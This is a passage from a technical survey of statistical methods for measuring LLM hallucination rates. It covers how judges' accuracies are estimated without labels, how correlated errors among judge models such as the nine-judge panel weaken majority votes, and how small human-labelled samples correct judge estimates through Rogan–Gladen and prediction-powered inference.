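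Five or six questions also give a poor estimate of how many responses are correct. Llama's responses to the same GPQA question tend to be nearly all right or nearly all wrong. For 37% of the questions, fewer than a tenth of its responses were correct, and for 21%, more than nine-tenths were correct. Based on the published distribution, an estimate from six questions has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, even with 600 graded responses. Grading one response to each of 600 questions would reduce the error to about 2 points. A company that monitors a chatbot can easily do this, because its users ask different questions.

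Weaver scored about 84% on average when Saad-Falcon and colleagues estimated the share of correct responses from 1% of the questions, and about 87% when they used 5%. Labelling more than 5% didn't help. The largest improvement was on GPQA, from 67.1% to 72.7%. Weaver's headline figure of 87.7% is therefore closer to its score with 5% of the questions labelled than with 1%.

### How many unlabelled answers it takes

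Estimating accuracies from agreement also requires enough unlabeled answers. With too few, the estimated weights can be worse than equal weights. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) works out how many answers are needed when LLM judges rate texts on a scale, such as 1 to 5.

AGORA is a method borrowed from educational testing, where examiners differ in how strict they are and how well they distinguish good work from bad. It estimates each judge's strictness and ability to distinguish good texts from bad, along with the quality of each text. A strict judge's 3 can then count for as much as a lenient judge's 4, and a judge who rates at random gets almost no weight. If judges rate the texts on several qualities, such as coherence and relevance, AGORA also uses the ratings for one quality to improve the estimates for another.

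Ahn analyses a simplified case with five judges whose ratings have correlations of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 with the true quality. Weights estimated from 23 texts have an even chance of beating a plain average, and weights estimated from 53 texts have a 90% chance. In simulations, estimated weights beat the average 47% of the time with 25 texts and 96% of the time with 100. The number of texts needed grows quickly as the judges' reliabilities get closer together, roughly quadrupling when the spread halves.

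These numbers are small, but so is the possible gain from better weights. With the best possible weights, the combined score in this example has a correlation of 0.89 with true quality, compared with 0.86 for a plain average. This is consistent with Dawes's finding that equal weights often do nearly as well as optimal ones.

The Dawid–Skene model needs more data than AGORA when judges use a rating scale, because it treats the ratings as unrelated categories. On a 5-point scale, it estimates 20 probabilities for each judge, while a version of AGORA for the same setting estimates five numbers. For one set of simulated judges, Ahn calculates that Dawid–Skene needs about 3.6 times as many texts as AGORA to reach the same accuracy on a 3-point scale, and 12 times as many on a 5-point scale. For two-way verdicts, such as "hallucinated" or "correct", both models need the same number of texts.

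Ahn also tested the methods on human ratings of summaries, chatbot replies and translations, using 100 random groups of five judges drawn from ten models. The table gives the rank correlation with the human ratings.

| Method | Summaries: 50 texts | Summaries: all | Replies: 50 texts | Replies: all | Translations: 50 texts | Translations: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
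| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| Drop the least-agreeing judge, then average | 0.538 | 0.562 | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain average on all three tasks with 50 texts, but better on all three with the full sets of 360 to 19,725 texts. AGORA beat the plain average throughout, but by less than 0.03. Dropping the judge that agrees least with the others, which takes a few lines of code, gave most of that benefit on summaries and translations.

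AGORA's combination of five randomly chosen judges also did about as well as the judge that turned out to be the best of the ten. That judge had correlations of 0.566, 0.704 and 0.432 on the full sets.

### From mathematics to factual claims

Weaver has a good record at choosing among answers to reasoning and mathematics questions, which only requires ranking a correct response above the wrong ones for the same question. A hallucination detector has to compare answers to different questions, and if a model has learned a misconception, the detector may have to flag all 100 of its responses to a question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that Weaver struggles on AIMO 2024, a set of very hard mathematics problems, because so few of the responses are correct. They also count a response as correct if its final answer is right, even if its explanation contains a false statement.

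The method can work on factual claims only if most of the detectors beat chance on them. The detectors that *PARALLAX* ran on RAGTruth would not have met this condition.

The detectors would also have to estimate the same thing. If three check an answer against a supplied document and two check it against the web, their votes don't depend on a single hidden label. When the document is out of date, the model may treat the document's version as correct and assign low accuracies to the web-based detectors because they disagree with it.

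Each detector's accuracy should also be fairly stable from one question to the next. In a test with a smaller Llama model and smaller verifiers, Saad-Falcon and colleagues grouped the questions by difficulty and tuned the thresholds for each group, which raised Weaver's average from 70.0% to 74.8%. They needed the true labels to form the groups. Accuracy probably varies even more across factual claims, since a judge may be far more accurate about capital cities than about local election rules.

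The covariance between detectors is also harder to measure when hallucinations are rare, because it shrinks with p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of answers that are hallucinated. Take two detectors that each catch 60% of hallucinated answers and flag 10% of correct ones. If half of the answers are hallucinated, about 1,400 unlabelled answers are enough to measure the covariance with a standard error of 10% of its value. At the 1.7% rate that *HalluPeer* found in peer reviews, it takes about 68,000. A popular chatbot produces that many answers quickly, but running every detector on them costs money. The base rate is also hard to estimate, since 100 graded answers would contain only one or two hallucinations.

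Finally, Weaver's equations and the weights it calculates from them both require the verifiers' errors to be close to independent. Many of its verifiers are versions of Llama or Qwen, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. If several verifiers have learned the same false fact, the method will count their agreement as evidence that they are accurate.

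## When detectors make the same mistakes: the nine-judge panel

Weaver's estimates depend on its verifiers making mostly independent errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far LLM judges' errors are from independent, using nine models from seven families. The judges were wrong on the same items so often that their nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones.

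### The panel and its task

The judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Most of them now have successors. For two of the three datasets, MNLI and SNLI, each judge read two short texts and decided whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For the third, AlphaNLI, the judge chose the more plausible of two explanations.

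The judges only compared texts, much as entailment models do when they check an answer against a source. This task didn't require determining whether a statement was true, so the results don't directly show how well a panel would fact-check.

Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common label as the truth. By that standard, the judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the MNLI items. Across the 36 pairs of judges, the correlation between the two judges' errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.391.

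### The effective number of votes

As the averaging formula for the WikiBio metrics showed, correlated errors limit how much averaging can reduce the error variance. The effective number of votes is the number of independent detectors that would reduce it as much as k detectors whose errors have a correlation of r:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For Kohli's panel on MNLI, this is

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

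As k grows, the result approaches 1/r, which is 2.56 here, so a panel of any size stays below about 2.6 effective votes if its judges are as correlated as these. Five judges provide 1.95 effective votes, and the last four add less than a quarter of a vote. The formula assumes that all pairs of judges are equally correlated, which they aren't, but a method without that assumption gave almost the same figure for all nine judges, 2.16.

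Kohli tried rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature, but the effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the mean correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

### Accuracy of the panel

The case for large panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that a majority vote becomes more accurate as voters are added, as long as they vote independently and each is better than chance. To see how accurate the panel would be if its judges made errors independently, Kohli estimated how often each judge confused one label with another on easy, medium and hard items. Kohli then simulated the panel by drawing each judge's vote separately at those rates and taking the majority.

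| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Majority vote of the nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Simulated independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

On MNLI, the real panel was 22 points less accurate than the simulated one. All nine judges gave the same label to 319 items, and that label was right for 290 of them (90.9%). Independent judges would almost never all be wrong together. Unanimous labels were still more reliable than the rest, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the other items, but a user who accepted every unanimous label without checking would have missed 29 errors.

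The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and clearly beat it on the other two datasets, but someone without labels wouldn't have known which judge to pick. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best on SNLI but only third on MNLI. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a randomly picked judge would be on average.

### How much of the overlap is ambiguity

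Some of the shared "errors" may not be errors. All nine judges disagreed with the most common human label on 51 MNLI items. Of these, 36 were in the third of the sample on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the people had chosen the panel's answer. When people are split almost evenly, choosing one label as the truth is partly arbitrary, and nine judges who prefer the other label are all marked wrong.

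Ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation between the models' errors. Kohli also drew ten human labels at random for each item and treated them as a panel. These labels are independent once the item is fixed, so any correlation between their errors comes from some items being harder or more ambiguous than others. On MNLI, the ten labels were worth 5.79 effective votes. That implies a correlation of about 0.08, compared with 0.391 for the models.

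The models' errors also overlapped on clear items. The panel had 2.67 effective votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot responses with a fixed answer for which one is better.

### Shared errors across models and companies

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found the same tendency in far more models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and measured how often two models picked the same option when both were wrong.

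| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Even unrelated models would agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing predicts, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models agree on a "wrong" answer. But some of the overlap is hard to explain in either of these ways. When two HELM models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between the models.

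More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after accounting for company and size. On HELM, agreement on wrong answers was about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, and 2.2 points higher when both models had the same developer. On Hugging Face, a shared developer or architecture mattered more than accuracy. A panel of the strongest available models may therefore be less diverse than its list of companies suggests.

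Shared mistakes also affect LLM judges that supply an answer key. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company.

Kohli's panel gives little support to the common advice to mix model families. Pairs from the same family had a mean error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between two models from different families, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the effective number of votes to 1.93.

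Mixing models can still catch some hallucinations that a single model repeats in every sample. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) proposes comparing answers from several models, hypothesizing that models with different training are less likely to share gaps in knowledge or make the same educated guess. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of invented references in Rust code, suggests that the benefit depends on the type of hallucination. In that study, 55% of the invented module references appeared in more than one model's output, compared with 25% of the other invented references. Comparing models would therefore miss many of the invented module references but expose most of the others.

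### Shared errors on factual claims

In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured shared errors in fact-checking. They took true claims based on Wikipedia and made false versions by changing a number or swapping a name, with 300 of each kind. Three small open models then judged the claims from memory. The judges' misses had a mean correlation of 0.402 for altered numbers and 0.368 for altered names, so on false claims the three judges were equivalent to about 1.7 independent votes.

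All three judges accepted an altered number 3.1 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For altered names, the ratio was 18.1. It is probably higher because each judge missed fewer altered names than altered numbers, so three independent misses would be very rare.

When Zhou and Lin gave the same three judges a trusted reference text, the three never accepted the same false claim. This is a best case, since real searches often return the wrong text, but it shows that evidence can correct errors that extra votes can't. Looking up evidence only when judges disagree is a common way to save money, but it can't catch a unanimous mistake. Zhou and Lin instead start by measuring how much the judges' errors overlap on labelled claims. If the overlap is high, the judges recheck every claim the majority accepted, using a reference.

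A simple formula shows what reducing the correlation can achieve. If two detectors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims and their misses have a correlation of r, then both miss

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would miss 4% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36 they both miss 9.8%, and with a correlation of 0.26 they both miss 8.2%. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but each detector misses only 15%, they both miss 6.8%. Replacing a detector with a less similar one can therefore help less than replacing it with a slightly more accurate one.

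Real models follow this pattern. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal states of 15 open models. Pairing models from different families rather than the same family lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both classifiers accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

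Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove, without labels, that models share some errors. They gave each model two opposite claims separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. Exactly one of these is true, so if two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted a false one. Across their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and these contradictions could prove at least 11% false. The check misses the shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent. It therefore gives only a minimum number of shared errors, and a low minimum doesn't show that the models are safe.

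### How shared errors mislead label-free estimates

Inferring accuracy from agreement can give badly wrong estimates when detectors share errors. In the earlier example, detectors A, B and C had accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. Their errors were independent, so each pair's agreement rate gave the product of the two detectors' s values, where s is 2 × accuracy − 1. The products were 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C.

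Now suppose that B and C have learned some of the same false facts. Their accuracies stay the same, but they are both wrong on 12% of answers instead of 6%. They therefore agree on 74% of answers instead of 62%, and the product calculated from their agreement rises from 0.24 to 0.48. A's errors are still independent of theirs. The same equations now give

s_A = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.48) ≈ 0.57

s_B = 0.48 / 0.57 ≈ 0.85

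s_C = 0.32 / 0.57 ≈ 0.57

| Detector | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate when B and C share errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 78% |

The detector that is actually best now looks no better than the worst, and B looks the best by far. An error correlation of only 0.33 between B and C was enough to cause this, less than the average in Kohli's panel.

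The combined verdict also becomes less accurate. With weights based on these estimates, any two detectors still outvote the third, so the result is a simple majority vote. It is now right 85.4% of the time, down from 90.2%, while A alone would be right 90% of the time. The stated confidence is even further off. If half of all answers are hallucinated, and B and C flag an answer that A accepts, the method puts the chance of a hallucination at 92%, but the true chance is 36%.

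With three detectors, the data would not reveal shared errors, because some set of three accuracies will always match the three agreement rates if the products are in a plausible range. Four detectors have six agreement rates and only four accuracies, so shared errors may show up as a poor fit. The fit may still be good, though, by coincidence or because all the detectors share the same error.

Kohli tested the Dawid–Skene method, which also assumes independent errors, on the nine judges' real votes. It scored lower than a plain majority vote on MNLI (70.7% against 72.0%), almost the same on SNLI (77.6% against 77.7%), and slightly higher on AlphaNLI (89.5% against 88.7%).

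### CARE: separating quality from shared biases

These methods assume that judges make errors independently, but a method can model shared errors instead. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each judge's score depends on the text's true quality and on other hidden factors that affect several judges, such as a preference for long answers. It tries to find these factors from the scores alone, then weights the judges by how strongly they respond to quality.

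CARE has two versions. CARE-SVD, for numerical scores, works in four steps:

1. It calculates how the judges' scores vary together, and inverts that table of covariances. An entry near zero in the inverted table means that two judges have no relationship beyond what the other judges' scores explain.
2. It splits the inverted table into two parts. One has few entries and represents direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of the same model. The other represents a small number of hidden factors that affect many judges.
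3. It ranks the hidden factors by strength and takes the strongest as quality.
4. It combines the scores, giving most weight to the judges that respond most to that factor.

One experiment shows the separation clearly. Ten LLMs, two human raters and two simple programs that reacted to length or keywords scored answers to questions. The strongest factor had large weights for the more capable LLMs and moderate weights for both humans. Another factor had its largest weight, 0.74, on one of the programs, and its next largest, 0.60, on a small Gemma model that apparently also rewarded length.

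Step 3 is the weak point because we can tell from the scores that judges share a factor, but not whether that factor is truth, length or confident wording. Zhao and colleagues reason that quality should affect nearly all judges, while a bias is usually weaker or limited to a few. In those of their six scoring tasks where there was more than one factor to choose from, treating the strongest factor as quality gave the lowest error or tied for it.

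Hallucination detectors could easily break this assumption. If six of ten detectors respond mainly to answer length and four to truth, length will probably be the strongest shared factor. CARE-SVD would then treat length as "quality" and give those six detectors most of the weight. Zhao and colleagues produced this failure in a simulation where most of the judges' scores depended only on a bias. As the bias grew stronger, the accuracy of CARE-SVD, majority voting and averaging fell towards chance.

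CARE-Tensor, the other version, stayed accurate in that simulation. It divides the judges into three groups with no direct links between them and measures how all three vary together, which provides information that pairwise comparisons don't. But the researchers gave it the correct groups and used a small labelled sample to decide which factor was quality. For real cases where the strongest factor may be a bias, they suggest collecting a small set of human ratings.

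CARE did better than other methods on most of the 12 benchmarks. On the six scoring tasks, CARE-SVD's average error was 5% to 33% lower than that of a plain average. On five of the six classification and preference tasks, either CARE-SVD or CARE-Tensor was the best method. But the choice of version mattered a great deal. When picking the better of two online responses, CARE-Tensor was right 69.5% of the time, a plain average 63.4%, and CARE-SVD 54.3%.

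The results also used more labels than the method's description suggests. Zhao and colleagues set aside 15% of each dataset and chose the settings that worked best on the true labels in that portion. For a dataset of 5,000 examples, that is 750 labels. None of the 12 benchmarks tests hallucination detection, although some of the ratings partly reflect accuracy.

### Ising models: representing links between judges

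Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, describe the links between judges directly. Ising models come from physics, where they represent magnets whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. Here, each judge casts a vote J of 0 or 1, and the probability of a set of votes, given the true label, is proportional to

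exp(Σ h_j J_j + Σ W_jk J_j J_k)

The second sum runs over pairs of judges. The number h_j measures judge j's own tendency to vote 1, and W_jk measures the link between judges j and k. If W_jk is positive, the two vote 1 together more often than their separate tendencies would predict. Setting every W to zero restores the assumption of independence.

If the links are the same for both labels, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but the links affect the weight estimates. If the links differ between labels, the best rule also takes into account which judges voted the same way. This could matter for hallucinations, since judges that share a gap in knowledge may agree more closely on false answers than on true ones.

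Ignoring the links between judges can reverse a confident verdict, as a constructed example shows. Judges 1 and 3 usually vote together, and judge 2 usually differs from them. Both labels are equally common, and on one item judge 1 votes 0 while the others vote 1. A method that uses each judge's exact error rates but assumes independence gives a 96.8% chance that the true label is 1. Including the links lowers that chance to 3.8%. The numbers are artificial, since judges 1 and 3 are wrong most of the time and this pattern of votes occurs on only about one item in 400, so the example doesn't show that such reversals are common.

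The approach also worked on real votes from six judges, including two Claude models, two Llama models and DeepSeek-R1. The simple majority needs no fitting, and Balasubramanian and colleagues fitted all the other methods below without labels.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising, same links for both labels | Ising, different links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
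| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

The summary task is the closest to hallucination detection, because the incorrect summaries contain invented factual inconsistencies. The best Ising model scored 68% on this task, eight points above a simple majority vote. That is still low, since about half of the summaries are correct and guessing would score about 50%.

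Estimating the links in an Ising model takes many answers. Six judges form 15 pairs, so the version whose links differ by label has 42 numbers to estimate, plus the share of each label. Balasubramanian and colleagues used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items. The number of links grows quickly as judges are added, so a panel as large as Weaver's would need far more data.

### Why 26.8% and 11% are not comparable

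CARE's main result is a 26.8% reduction in error. Kohli reports that established aggregation methods close at most 11% of the gap between a majority vote and independent voting. The first figure doesn't refute the second, because it is a percentage of the error rather than of that gap.

CARE's figure comes from UltraFeedback, a set of chatbot responses with quality scores. The combined score differed from the true score by an average of 0.851 with majority voting and 0.623 with CARE-SVD, which is 26.8% lower. A plain average, the more natural choice for numerical scores, had an error of 0.686, and CARE-SVD's error was 9% lower than that.

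Kohli's figure comes from AlphaNLI, where the Dawid–Skene method raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. That is 0.8 points out of a possible 7.6, or about 11% of the gap. The same gain reduced the share of wrong answers by 7%, from 11.3% to 10.5%.

If a method removed 26.8% of the panel's wrong answers on MNLI, the error rate would fall from 28.0% to 20.5%, closing only about a third of the 22-point gap. Kohli's and CARE's results could therefore both be right, because a method could remove many errors and still fall far short of what independent judges would achieve. No experiment compares the two directly, since Kohli didn't test CARE, and CARE's judges were much smaller models working on different tasks.

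The evidence does not fully support Kohli's claim that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation. One of the tested methods weights each judge by its accuracy, measured with true labels. If the weights are the accuracies themselves, they run from about 0.64 to 0.72 on MNLI, and any five judges still outweigh the other four. The weights could then do little except break ties, which would explain why they changed nothing on the tasks with two options, where nine votes cannot tie. Weights that also took the correlations into account closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

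On SNLI, a weighting scheme that put all the weight on Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have raised accuracy from 77.7% to 84.2%, closing 46% of the gap. None of the methods produced this weighting from the votes alone, but a few hundred labelled items would probably have been enough to identify it.

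## Correcting cheap estimates with a few verified labels

A few hundred human labels can also correct a single judge's estimate of how often a system hallucinates. Suppose a company runs an LLM judge on 10,000 of its chatbot's answers, and the judge flags 20% of them as hallucinations. People then check a random sample of 200 answers.

| | Judge flags | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 23 | 6 | 29 |
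| Correct | 17 | 154 | 171 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

On this sample, the judge flags about 80% of the hallucinated answers and accepts about 90% of the correct ones. The calculations below use these rounded figures.

### Correcting the raw rate

The judge's 20% mixes real hallucinations with false alarms. If θ is the true hallucination rate, then

share flagged = 0.80 × θ + 0.10 × (1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

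θ = (0.20 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) ≈ 0.14

In 10,000 answers, that is about 1,430 hallucinations. The judge's 2,000 flags consist of about 1,140 of these hallucinations and about 860 correct answers.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines instead treat the judge's verdicts as ground truth or rely on rough fixes, such as combining several prompts.

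The raw rate can be too high or too low. With this judge, a system that hallucinates 5% of the time appears to hallucinate 13.5% of the time, and one that hallucinates 50% of the time appears to hallucinate 45% of the time. The raw rate is correct only when θ is 33%, where misses and false alarms cancel out.

A company can also use the formula in reverse to test whether its system's true failure rate is under a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts the limit on true failures into a limit on the judge's flags. Here, a 10% limit on failures becomes a 17% limit on flags (0.10 + 0.70 × 0.10). The judge flags 20%, so the chatbot appears to exceed the limit, although the company still has to allow for sampling error.

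### Uncertainty in the judge's error rates

The false-alarm rate of 10% comes from 171 answers and has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. A true rate of 12.3% or 7.7% would change the corrected hallucination rate to 11% or 17%. The recall of 80% comes from 29 answers, so its standard error is larger, at 7.4 points, but a recall of 73% or 87% would only change the corrected rate to 16% or 13%. An error in the false-alarm rate has a larger effect because that rate applies to the six in seven answers that are correct.

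Lee and colleagues combine these uncertainties in one formula. Let p be the share flagged, r the recall, f the false-alarm rate, N the number of answers the judge scores, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of hallucinated and correct answers in the checked sample. The variance of the corrected rate is then about

[p(1 − p)/N + θ² r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀] / (r − f)²

The three terms in the square brackets are 0.000016, 0.000114 and 0.000386. Dividing their sum by 0.70² gives 0.00105, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.032. A 95% interval runs from about 8% to 21%.

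The company would have gotten a more precise estimate without the judge. Counting 29 hallucinations in the 200 checked answers gives a rate of 14.5% with a standard error of 0.025. The correction is less precise because it uses the 200 checks only to measure the judge's errors, not to count how many of those answers were hallucinated.

A sufficiently accurate judge would reverse this result. Lee and colleagues' condition requires a judge that is equally accurate on both kinds of answer to be right about 91% of the time when the true rate is 14%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two responses is better, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier task.

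Lee and colleagues tested the intervals on Chatbot Arena. They repeatedly drew a random tenth of the votes as the checked sample and estimated the win rate of each of six models. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

### Prediction-powered inference

A different method uses the checked sample to measure the average gap between human and judge labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it for scientific data in fields such as astronomy and ecology. It requires no assumptions about how the model makes its predictions. The estimate is

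judge's rate on the unchecked answers + average of (human label − judge label) on the checked ones

where 1 means hallucinated and 0 means correct. In the sample, the judge misses 6 hallucinations and raises 17 false alarms, so the average gap is (6 − 17)/200, or −5.5 points. The estimate is 20 − 5.5 = 14.5%.

The standard error depends mainly on how much the gap varies from answer to answer. Its variance is 0.111, compared with 0.122 for the human labels themselves, so the standard error is

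√(0.111/200 + 0.16/9,800) ≈ 0.024

That barely improves on the 0.025 from the human labels alone. The judge is wrong on 11% of answers, nearly as many as are hallucinated, so estimating its errors is almost as hard as estimating the hallucination rate directly. If it marked only 80% of correct answers as correct, instead of 90%, the standard error would rise to 0.030, worse than using the human labels alone.

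*PPI++* (2023) fixes this problem by giving the judge an adjustable weight w:

estimate = human rate on the 200 + w × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the 200)

Suppose the judge happened to flag 23% of the checked answers but only 20% of the rest. The checked sample would then probably contain too many hallucinations, so the formula lowers the human rate by w × 3 points. Setting w to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the plain version.

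To find the best weight, let H be the human label and J the judge's. The company knows the judge's rate on the other 9,800 answers almost exactly, so the variance of the estimate is about

(1/200) × [Var(H) − 2w Cov(H, J) + w² Var(J)]

This is smallest when w = Cov(H, J)/Var(J). If ρ is the correlation between H and J, the variance is then

(1 − ρ²) × Var(H)/200

The judge correctly flags 11.43% of all answers, so the covariance is 0.1143 − 0.1429 × 0.20 = 0.0857. With Var(H) = 0.1224 and Var(J) = 0.16, the best weight is 0.54, and

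ρ² = 0.0857² / (0.1224 × 0.16) = 0.375

The judge therefore removes 37.5% of the variance. Getting the same reduction from human labels alone would take 1/(1 − 0.375) = 1.6 times as many, so 200 labels with the judge give about the same variance as 320 without it.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the Rogan–Gladen correction is the same formula with a weight of 1/(r − f), which is 1.43 here. All four estimates therefore differ only in the weight given to the judge.

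| Method | Weight on the judge | Standard error | Worth in human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.025 | 200 |
| Prediction-powered, best weight | 0.54 | 0.020 | about 320 |
| Prediction-powered, plain | 1 | 0.024 | about 210 |
| Correction for judge error | 1.43 | 0.032 | about 120 |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that, in large samples, plain prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the correction for judge error, which explains the order of the last two rows.

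Running the judge on a million answers instead of 10,000 would hardly change the standard error, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 verified labels. A better judge would help more. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, GPT-5 mini had a recall of 99.5% and a false-alarm rate of 8.5%. At a hallucination rate of 14%, 200 labels combined with a judge that accurate would give about the same precision as 500 labels without a judge.

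### A limit on the savings

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on this reduction in human labels. They showed that no unbiased method can beat the best-weighted version if the checked sample is random and the method uses only the human and judge labels. They also showed that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge's labels are correct no more often than the answers of the model under test, so such a judge can at most double the effective number of human labels.

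A judge that clears every answer shows the reason for the condition. In the example, it agrees with the truth on 85.7% of answers, because that is how often the chatbot is right, but its verdicts give no information about which answers are wrong. A judge with the same agreement rate would be more informative if it caught every hallucination and raised one false alarm for each. Half its flags would be wrong, and ρ² would be 0.42.

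The company's judge is right about 88.6% of answers, so it is slightly more accurate than the chatbot and the factor of two doesn't strictly apply. Dorner and colleagues give a more general limit. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, where ε is at most 1, the labels are worth at most 2/ε times their number. Here ε is 0.8, so the limit is 2.5, above the judge's 1.6.

Actual savings were usually smaller than the limit. When Dorner and colleagues used strong models to judge others on MMLU, the gain stayed below two except for Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. With GPT-4 judging responses on MT-Bench, a chatbot test, the gain came close to two for some models but never exceeded it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the gain, to slightly above two for a model 5% less accurate than the judge.

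A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of verified labels needed. If 1% of answers are hallucinated and a judge flags 1% at random, it will agree with the truth about 98% of the time. The share of answers it flags will also be right on average, but its verdicts will be uncorrelated with the truth.

The limit matters most for new models that outperform every available judge, and less when judging is easier than answering. For example, a judge that reads a trusted source may be far more accurate than a chatbot that answers from memory, which would make it possible to use even fewer verified labels.

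### Drawing the checked sample

All these calculations assume that people check a random sample of the answers the company wants to know about. A sample of answers that users complained about, for example, would contain a higher share of hallucinations than the full set.

Even a random sample can contain the wrong mix of questions. Valjakka and colleagues drew about 100 questions from each of three datasets and found hallucination rates of 72% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and about 30% on each of the other two. The overall rate was 45%, but it would have been about 35% if only a tenth of the questions had come from HotpotQA. They rightly say the sample is meant for comparing labelling methods, not for estimating how common hallucinations are.

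A deliberately uneven sample can be better than a simple random one if the company knows each answer's chance of selection. The judge has already sorted the answers into 2,000 flagged and 8,000 cleared, and the flagged ones are much more uncertain, since 57% are hallucinated compared with 3.6% of the cleared ones. The most precise split checks 80 flagged answers and 120 cleared ones. If reviewers find 46 hallucinations among the flagged answers and 4 among the cleared ones, the estimate is

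0.20 × 46/80 + 0.80 × 4/120 ≈ 0.14

Without the weights of 0.20 and 0.80, the estimated rate would be 25%. This design has a standard error of about 0.0175, so its 200 labels give about the same precision as 400 labels sampled uniformly at random. It can do better than the best-weighted random sample because Dorner and colleagues' proof, as they point out, covers only uniform sampling.

The advantage is greater when hallucinations are rare. At the 1.7% rate that *HalluPeer* found, the same judge would make 200 randomly chosen labels worth only about 220, while the 80–120 split would still make them worth about 400. But the 120 cleared answers would usually contain no hallucinations, which would make the ordinary formula for a 95% interval unreliable, so a company in this position needs more labels.

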